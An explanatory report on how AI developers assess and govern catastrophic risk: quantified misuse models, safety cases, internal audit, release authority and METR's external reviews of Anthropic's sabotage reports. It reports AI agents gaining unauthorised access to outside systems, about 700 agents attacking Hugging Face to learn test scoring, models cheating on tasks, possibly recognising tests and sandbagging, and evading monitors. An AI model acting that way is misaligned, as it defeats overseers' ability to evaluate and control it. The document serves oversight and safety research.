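Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce p(t) because people have to spend part of their time evading them.

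Suppose that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that half give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. With an unprotected model, each week of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so 5 people in the first group succeed and 15 in the second, for a total of 20. Suppose safeguards then force people to spend a week on evasion for every week of useful help. That halves everyone's useful time, so 10 succeed. If 4 would have succeeded without an AI model, the safeguards have cut the model's contribution from 16 successes to 6. Whether 6 is low enough depends on the tolerance.

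Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious enough to be safe. One of the six is that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards, would violate that assumption because everyone could use it once somebody published it.

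Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to see how fast a developer would have to react. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month is in time. But the calculation counts only attempts that take more than two weeks, and a month would be far too long if an attacker needed a few days. They leave fast attacks as an open problem and call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. The method is more convincing for slow projects, such as making a weapon, than for many cyberattacks.

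### What the quantified models have found

When a harm is common, a developer can test a control by counting incidents before and after introducing it. *Belief at Risk* (2026) proposes this for AI agents. If controls eliminate 80% of the risk, 20% remains. For a catastrophe that has never happened, both counts are zero, so the developer has to model the pathway to it instead.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per successful attack. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, human experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI models solved harder benchmark tasks. They each gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons with the others, and then estimated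 again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. A computer then drew random combinations of values from the ranges to produce a range for the total damage per year. This sampling is the last of the six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The estimated damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the simulated experts, who sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so excluded its most damaging outcomes.

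These estimates are worth making, but there is not yet good reason to rely on them. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One of them gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having taken the baseline into account. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them because a number lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a rating such as "low" does not.

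In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) go as far as comparing estimated harm with a tolerance. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this sum among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts an AI model would make possible, what share would succeed, and how much each success would cost. For phishing, they estimate 16 million extra attempts a year, a 12% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success, for a total of $19.2 billion a year.

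They calculated the added damage from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, under several kinds of access. The columns show how this figure changes with the estimate of what cybercrime already costs.

| Who can use the model | Added damage a year if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
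| Anyone can use it on the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is $1 billion a year, borrowed loosely from California law, which applies it to a single incident. To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them. That percentage is a threshold for a control indicator. An auditor could check whether safeguards meet it by measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks, jailbreaks work, and criminals take over customers' accounts.

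The inputs are weak, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose most of the values, including the effect of each kind of access, to illustrate the method. They also estimate one important input in two ways, with very different results. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, so they put its success rate in such attacks at 60%. Multiplying the estimated chances of success in each phase of the attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy.

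The total also depends little on what the AI model can do. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated damage comes from phishing and other simple crime. The permitted access would rise only from 1.5% to 2%. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the simulated attack at all, under fixed test conditions, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figure.

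Open access to the model would add more than $1 billion a year in damage even with the lowest estimate of what cybercrime costs. The calculation leaves out the use of AI for defence, but even if defenders offset all the added damage from simple crime, about $18 billion of the central estimate would remain. The favourable result for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on guesses about how many criminals would pass the vetting.

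Models of this kind are generally better at showing that safeguards are inadequate than that they are adequate. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that a risk model covers only some possible scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound. If the modelled scenarios alone exceed the developer's risk tolerance, the safeguards are inadequate. A total within the tolerance doesn't show that they are adequate, because the unmodelled scenarios could add enough risk to exceed it.

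To handle uncertainty, the workshop's participants favoured estimating to the nearest order of magnitude, testing which inputs change the result when varied, and building several risk models on different assumptions. Two risk models may give different estimates of the damage but both show that identity checks prevent more of it than filters do. That is enough to decide what to strengthen first, but not whether to release the AI model.

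### When there is no record, or the model knows it is a test

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody can check an estimate against the record. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological weapons work. Claude Opus 4 raised scores to 1.82 times the level without it, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so this difference could be chance, or Opus 4.6 may have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

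A developer that can't trust such a result can act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, applying its "High" biological classification without definitive evidence that the model met it. This is a sound approach for safeguards meant to stop users, but it doesn't help with safeguards meant to stop the model itself. When a developer stages escape attempts to test a classifier, as in the opening table, the model may know that it is being watched, so the test may not show how it would try to escape otherwise.

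Loss of control is also the risk with the least history to learn from. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides it into misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring, and splits these into 13 aspects that evaluators can measure. These aspects are candidate risk indicators, but with no past losses of control for comparison, it is hard to know which scores indicate danger.

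### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case sets out all these measurements and assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them. It consists of a main claim, an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases (arguments that a model cannot do the harm) from control cases (arguments that mitigations prevent it). Once a model has crossed its capability threshold, the developer needs a control case.

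A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The claims and evidence in this table come from the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, and the defeaters are illustrations.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled attackers also benefit |
| Testers are more competent than the novices they stand in for | The developer hires them for their skill, pays them well for success and gives them no shares | Novices use tricks that experts have published |
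| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | The two differ only in how often the developer patches holes | The model also runs somewhere without filters |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing | A newer model can |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written procedures | An attack takes days |

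Anthropic's contractor platforms would have invalidated the claim about the tested safeguards for eleven months. The evidence about faking is from early 2025 and needs to be checked again for every new model. Elsewhere in the case, the evidence is often just "expert assessment". The format doesn't strengthen that evidence, but it shows a reviewer how much of the argument depends on it.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how confident a reader can be in such an argument. They used a fragment of a case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. A reader had to be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the whole, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would drop to about 70%. A complete case has many more than seven parts, and Barrett and colleagues doubt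 that anyone can reach 99.3% confidence on questions about the future.

They suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that the claim still has support if one fails. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound have only a 4% chance of both failing. But arguments, like filters, can fail together. If both rely on the same team of testers, one mistake by that team could undermine both.

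The people who write a safety case may want it to succeed. A developer with a release date can collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws. This is more promising than asking the writers to be objective, provided that the challengers are paid to refute the case and lose nothing if the release is late.

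A developer can make challengers' work easier by publishing its own doubts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case with a table of defeaters. The defeaters came from an earlier case, a group brainstorm and the drafting process, and some are still open. Many of them would defeat the case if it relied only on the model's inability to do harm, but they matter less because it relies mainly on controls.

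An open defeater therefore doesn't prove that a case fails, but somebody has to work out how much harm could follow if the doubt is right. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers accept a remaining doubt only if the developer has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. In the two-filter example, both filters might fail against the same attempts, which would add up to 90 successful attempts a year, above the tolerance of 20. The developer can't accept that doubt, so it has to test the filters together before it releases the model.

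## Can a developer check its own mapping?

A developer may need to test two filters together when its release is planned for the following week. Whether it runs the test depends on who inside the company can insist on it. Most listed companies, and banks in particular, settle such questions in advance with an arrangement called the three lines of defence.

### Three lines of defence

In this arrangement, the teams that build and run a product own its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance help those teams and also challenge them. Internal audit, a unit independent of management, examines both groups and reports to the board of directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that a board needs such a unit because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them only what they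 think the directors want to hear. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust what the head of risk reports to it about the company's level of risk.

The opening table has a row on the theft of model weights. The mitigation is time-limited access that more than one person must approve, and the evidence is a simulated break-in. Each group might ask the following questions about this row.

| Who asks | Questions |
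|---|---|
| Head of security, who owns the risk | Who can copy the weights today? Whose access should have expired? How far did the specialists get in the last simulated break-in? |
| Risk team, which oversees the head of security | Could one manager put pressure on both approvers? Did the specialists try to take over an employee's computer, as the pathway describes? Is the remaining risk within the tolerance? |
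| Internal audit, which examines both | Do the access logs match what the head of security reports? Who chose the targets for the simulated break-in? Has the risk team ever rejected a result? |

An auditor could pick 60 access grants at random from the logs and check that two people approved each one. If one grant in 20 lacked a second approval, the chance that the sample would include none of those grants is 0.95⁶⁰, about 5%. A sample with no missing approvals would satisfy a compliance audit, but an intruder who had taken over both approvers' computers could still get through. Internal audit, as Schuett defines it, covers the adequacy of a company's risk management as well as its effectiveness, so the auditor should also report that weakness.

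### The argument for internal audit

When Schuett last revised his article, in 2024, he found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit unit, a chief risk officer or a board committee for risk. He argues that an audit unit would find flaws that the people responsible for them would have trouble seeing.

His main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators may never test for a certain capability, so an auditor could examine how they choose their tests and find out what other companies test for. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to the real world, so an auditor could try to predict later results from earlier ones and see how often the predictions fail. The evaluators may also have built the model and want to release it, so an auditor could attend their discussions and challenge convenient interpretations of the results. Finally, a model may only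 pretend to behave well, which an auditor with enough technical skill could test for directly.

Schuett also expects an internal audit unit to help the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Altman returned, and some of the directors had to resign. Schuett says nobody can tell whether an audit unit would have changed this, but the case shows how much can depend on what a board knows. He adds that the unit could take whistleblowers' complaints. An engineer who feared dismissal could then go to someone outside the management chain without taking secrets out of the company.

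Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. First, it takes up researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers can gain control of the audit unit through informal influence, even if the organisation chart makes it independent. Third, the unit's value depends on its auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and internal auditing. He suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance specialists in auditing.

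Schuett responds to the concern about friction by arguing that a delay may be in the company's own interest. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But anyone could see those mistakes at once. Fear of that kind of embarrassment gives a company much less reason to spend months on preventing a catastrophe that will probably not happen, so self-interest alone won't make it welcome the auditors.

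Evidence from other industries favours internal audit, but it is indirect. Studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. These are mostly associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Those auditors also had established methods, which did not exist for frontier AI. Schuett concludes that internal audit is an obvious first step but may not be sufficient, and the evidence supports that modest conclusion.

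### How to build an audit unit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out design choices for internal audits, including their scope. It distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. A model audit checks whether capability tests reflect real behaviour and whether classifiers block what they should. A system audit checks whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in daily operation. A governance audit checks who can approve or override a decision, and whether the board hears about it.

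Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longest, but they can miss broken controls. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and incident policies but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms is a good argument for system audits. The Next Web reported that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging by the biological-weapons classifiers on those platforms. A model audit could have shown that the classifiers worked, and a governance audit could have shown that every approval was in order, without revealing the gap. In a system audit, the auditor would have checked whether the classifiers ran everywhere the models did. An auditor who requested classifier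 logs from each platform would have received none from these and could have reported their absence as a finding.

A company can staff its audit function with its own employees, an outside firm, or both. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may not believe them. Anyone who joins from a safety team may end up auditing controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who plans the work and brings in specialists for particular audits. The British bank Monzo outsourced the whole function at first, then shared it, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

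The head of audit should report to the board or its audit committee, and the board should approve the audit plan. The auditors should work separately from the product and safety teams. They should also have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models, which is hard to achieve in a company that pays its staff partly in shares.

Timing is the weakest part of the design. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite one major AI release about every 110 days. At that pace, more than three models would come out between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Automated auditing could run continuously, but somebody would have to audit the tools.

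Nobody has yet shown that internal assurance works at an AI company. Signatories of the EU Code must make someone responsible for it, but in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' checks went beyond model tests and security certificates to company-wide governance.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's risk reports and also decide on the releases that depend on them. Under Anthropic's current policy, the officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and oversees its implementation. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An executive with both jobs oversees risks that his own research creates, an arrangement the three lines are meant to prevent.

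The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. The board also approves changes to the policy.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviews this work internally. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, its leader called the team a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in the company's evaluations and safeguards. Its feedback went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. The current policy doesn't name the team, but it requires internal criticism of every risk report and requires that the criticism go to the board with the report. The team was still doing such reviews in 2026, when METR received a draft of the team's review of the sabotage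 report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

The team has the technical skill that Schuett fears auditors will lack, because it also trains models to misbehave in order to study them. But this research creates its own conflict of interest. The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a claim based on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". If the team supplied that experience, it should not review the claim.

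Other employees can object as well. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and anyone on the staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. The board receives a summary of these complaints every quarter, and if one concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of management or to report to the board, so it does not provide for internal audit in Schuett's sense.

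OpenAI gives its board a more explicit veto. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The group reports to management and cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until its concerns had been met.

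Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go into general release only if an internal body, the "appropriate governance function", finds its safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave three examples of such a body: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Schuett had described the Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. These bodies formally have more power than Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal reviewers, since a release needs their consent. But the framework doesn't specify whom they answer to, so an outsider cannot tell how freely they could refuse.

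### What insiders can find

Insiders are best at testing connection and currency, because both depend on details that change from week to week. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic prepared its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Most of the work was asking who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. The answers came from hundreds of people. The team found that two or three of its nine pathways depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. An outsider who didn't know the file system would have been very unlikely to ask about it.

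The work also led Anthropic to correct its own theory. It had planned to argue separately that the model was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that the model had no intention of it, and that staff would catch it in time. When the team looked at the systems in place, it found that none of the three arguments was strong enough alone, which earlier exercises on imaginary models had not shown. The team therefore assembled several dozen smaller claims and applied them to each pathway.

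Insiders can be fast when they know what to look for. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began to search its own test transcripts. Nine days later Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A full assessment takes far longer. The pilot report took about six months and came out long after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. Bowman expects later reports to be quicker.

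### What they overlook together

The same nine days are also evidence against self-checking. Anthropic already had the transcripts but searched them only after another company's accident. Similarly, in April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside warning that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that staff contained the problem within 90 minutes. But this route to the models had been open for several weeks.

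Colleagues also share beliefs that none of them thinks to check. While preparing the pilot report, Anthropic's staff misunderstood one another about whether training might have taught the models to leave harmful plans out of their written reasoning. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* quotes the company as saying that this "became clear only in response to questions from METR". The Stress-Testing Team had access to the same information as the staff who wrote the report, so lack of access doesn't explain why the confusion came out only when an outsider asked questions.

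Insiders are better placed than outsiders to make a mapping complete, because only they can list every place where a model runs. But they often fail to use this advantage and are likely to leave out whatever the company has stopped noticing. A developer can reduce the problem by having people from other departments do the search, though they will still share many of the same assumptions.

Anthropic has also tried using its own model, Mythos 5, as a reviewer. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes the model had produced useful criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A review like this can quickly find inconsistencies in a large record, but it is poor evidence on the August report's main question, because a model with hidden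 aims would have reason to approve a report that failed to detect them.

### Deciding that the safeguards are enough

A developer's own staff can do much of the measurement that a test of sufficiency requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways round the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic compared the two on bounties that ran from April to September 2026 and declared the goal met in October. Such a system is valuable because it can attack every new version of a safeguard. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so someone outside the company should repeat the comparison.

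Measurement does not settle how much risk is acceptable, and insiders have the most to lose from answering that question honestly. An employee who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release may delay colleagues' work and lower the value of their own shares. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem, since it bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but its internal reviewers depend on it for their salaries.

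Deadlines have already limited how fully Anthropic addressed criticism of its reports. Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's criticisms as fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. It also said that more time could have resolved some of its disagreements with the reviewers of the pilot report. Publishing an imperfect report on time is defensible, but letting a deadline cut short the response to criticism would be dangerous when deciding whether to release a model.

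Insiders don't always choose the convenient answer. Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides before the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in August. On 30 November 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nobody outside the company had forced this costly decision, but an executive made it, and nothing in Anthropic's policy would have allowed the Stress-Testing Team to impose it.

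## What have outside reviewers found at real developers?

While reviewing the pilot report on sabotage, METR asked questions that revealed Anthropic's confusion about its own training. Over the next seven months, METR published reviews of two more of Anthropic's risk arguments. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but objected to part of the reasoning.

### The pilot report

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. The team could read the passages Anthropic planned to redact, a draft review by the Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October, ten weeks after the work began.

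METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so a plan to deceive its testers would probably have shown up in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might not need a complex plan to behave well during a test. It could learn in training to recognise tests without writing about it, and Anthropic's tests would then be less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought serious sabotage was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

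METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions required for two of the nine pathways, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might conceivably manage such sabotage if there were no precautions.

METR checked facts it could not observe by having Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions behind the argument. This revealed the confusion about training. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure on the written reasoning was negligible, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic found that this might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

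METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

The review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's comments listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion. At METR's request, Anthropic also told readers more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. METR considered the redactions reasonable because publishing the details would have helped competitors and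 done little for safety.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, answered more than two dozen questions, and received METR's draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and METR published separate reviews of the two versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low but not negligible", but raises two major objections to the argument for it.

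METR objected that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour relied on artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise. METR had also seen misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. In its own tests, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic had missed these minor cases, it might have missed worse ones. METR was therefore "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It agreed, or mostly agreed, with all the other main claims.

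The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

METR also noticed that Anthropic's 2026 report left out a condition from the 2025 report, which had applied to future models only if no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Another developer with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage than Anthropic did. METR still listed the omission as a significant issue in its review of the revised version.

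The revisions allowed METR to drop two other significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had originally treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals. It had also not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Both major objections remained because answering them would have required new experiments.

Anthropic privately told METR that there were problems with the method of one experiment in its report, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report claimed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

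Anthropic had redacted five passages. METR thought that publishing them would have done the company some harm without telling the public much about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it only had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about training.

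### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most critical of the three. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none of them thought it could.

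METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. The wording may also have influenced them. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

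Five employees had at first given other answers. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. It reported that the five had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one missing answer.

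Anthropic would have missed a risk pathway even with a perfect survey, because it considered only whether AI could automate research completely. METR pointed out that progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the overall direction.

Anthropic's expected corrections were small. The report would include the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. These changes allowed METR to drop one significant issue and one minor one, but rewording the report could not fix the survey. METR had no specific redactions to judge in this chapter, though much of the chapter's evidence was unpublished.

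METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In the March review, METR had also said that several weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident.

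This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it was not available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. A developer that uses a model only internally never gets such evidence. In both cases the developer's own argument has to be strong enough without it, and METR found that Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6 fell short of this.

### From reviewing an argument to making one

In all three reviews, METR started from Anthropic's claims and asked whether the evidence supported them. This kind of review can find a missing step in a developer's argument, as METR did with partial automation, but the developer has still chosen what is reviewed. METR also wants outsiders to make their own assessments, using their own threat models and evidence.

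METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also examined how well such a group could withstand the company's security and monitoring. METR chose the subject itself. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

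METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face incident in July showed that a developer's internal agents could carry out an unauthorised attack over several days, although it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

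The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on the earlier reviews. But a company could leave the project without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether any did. METR avoided comparisons that would stand out, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company. METR also gave each participant a private report, but the public summary does not describe any changes the companies made as a result.

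### Two assessments inside developers

An embedded assessment gives evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. An Anthropic employee had proposed the assessment.

The researcher, who stood in for a misbehaving agent, got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and planning would have flagged the attempt almost immediately. That conclusion depends on models planning in writing. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR mentioned preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off.

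The assessment gave Anthropic specific vulnerabilities to fix, which none of the reviews of written arguments had done. But one person looked at only some of the monitors at one company, and a different tester might have found different weaknesses.

The second embedded assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. A developer that protected only its answer keys after such an incident would therefore leave exposed the scoring information that the agents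 were apparently after.

OpenAI had planned on two days but invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate, according to *Brief independent investigation*. Charnock and colleagues note that even then, the three investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those the report notes.

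The investigation gave the public an account of the agents' motives that did not come from OpenAI. But it examined past behaviour and did not establish whether OpenAI's repaired safeguards could prevent another attack.

### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Developers took part in all these assessments voluntarily. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report on a model past its automated-research threshold is significantly redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The Trust gained this power on 29 April 2026. It can request a review of a whole report or of certain sections, and the result can be public or private.

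Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted, meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

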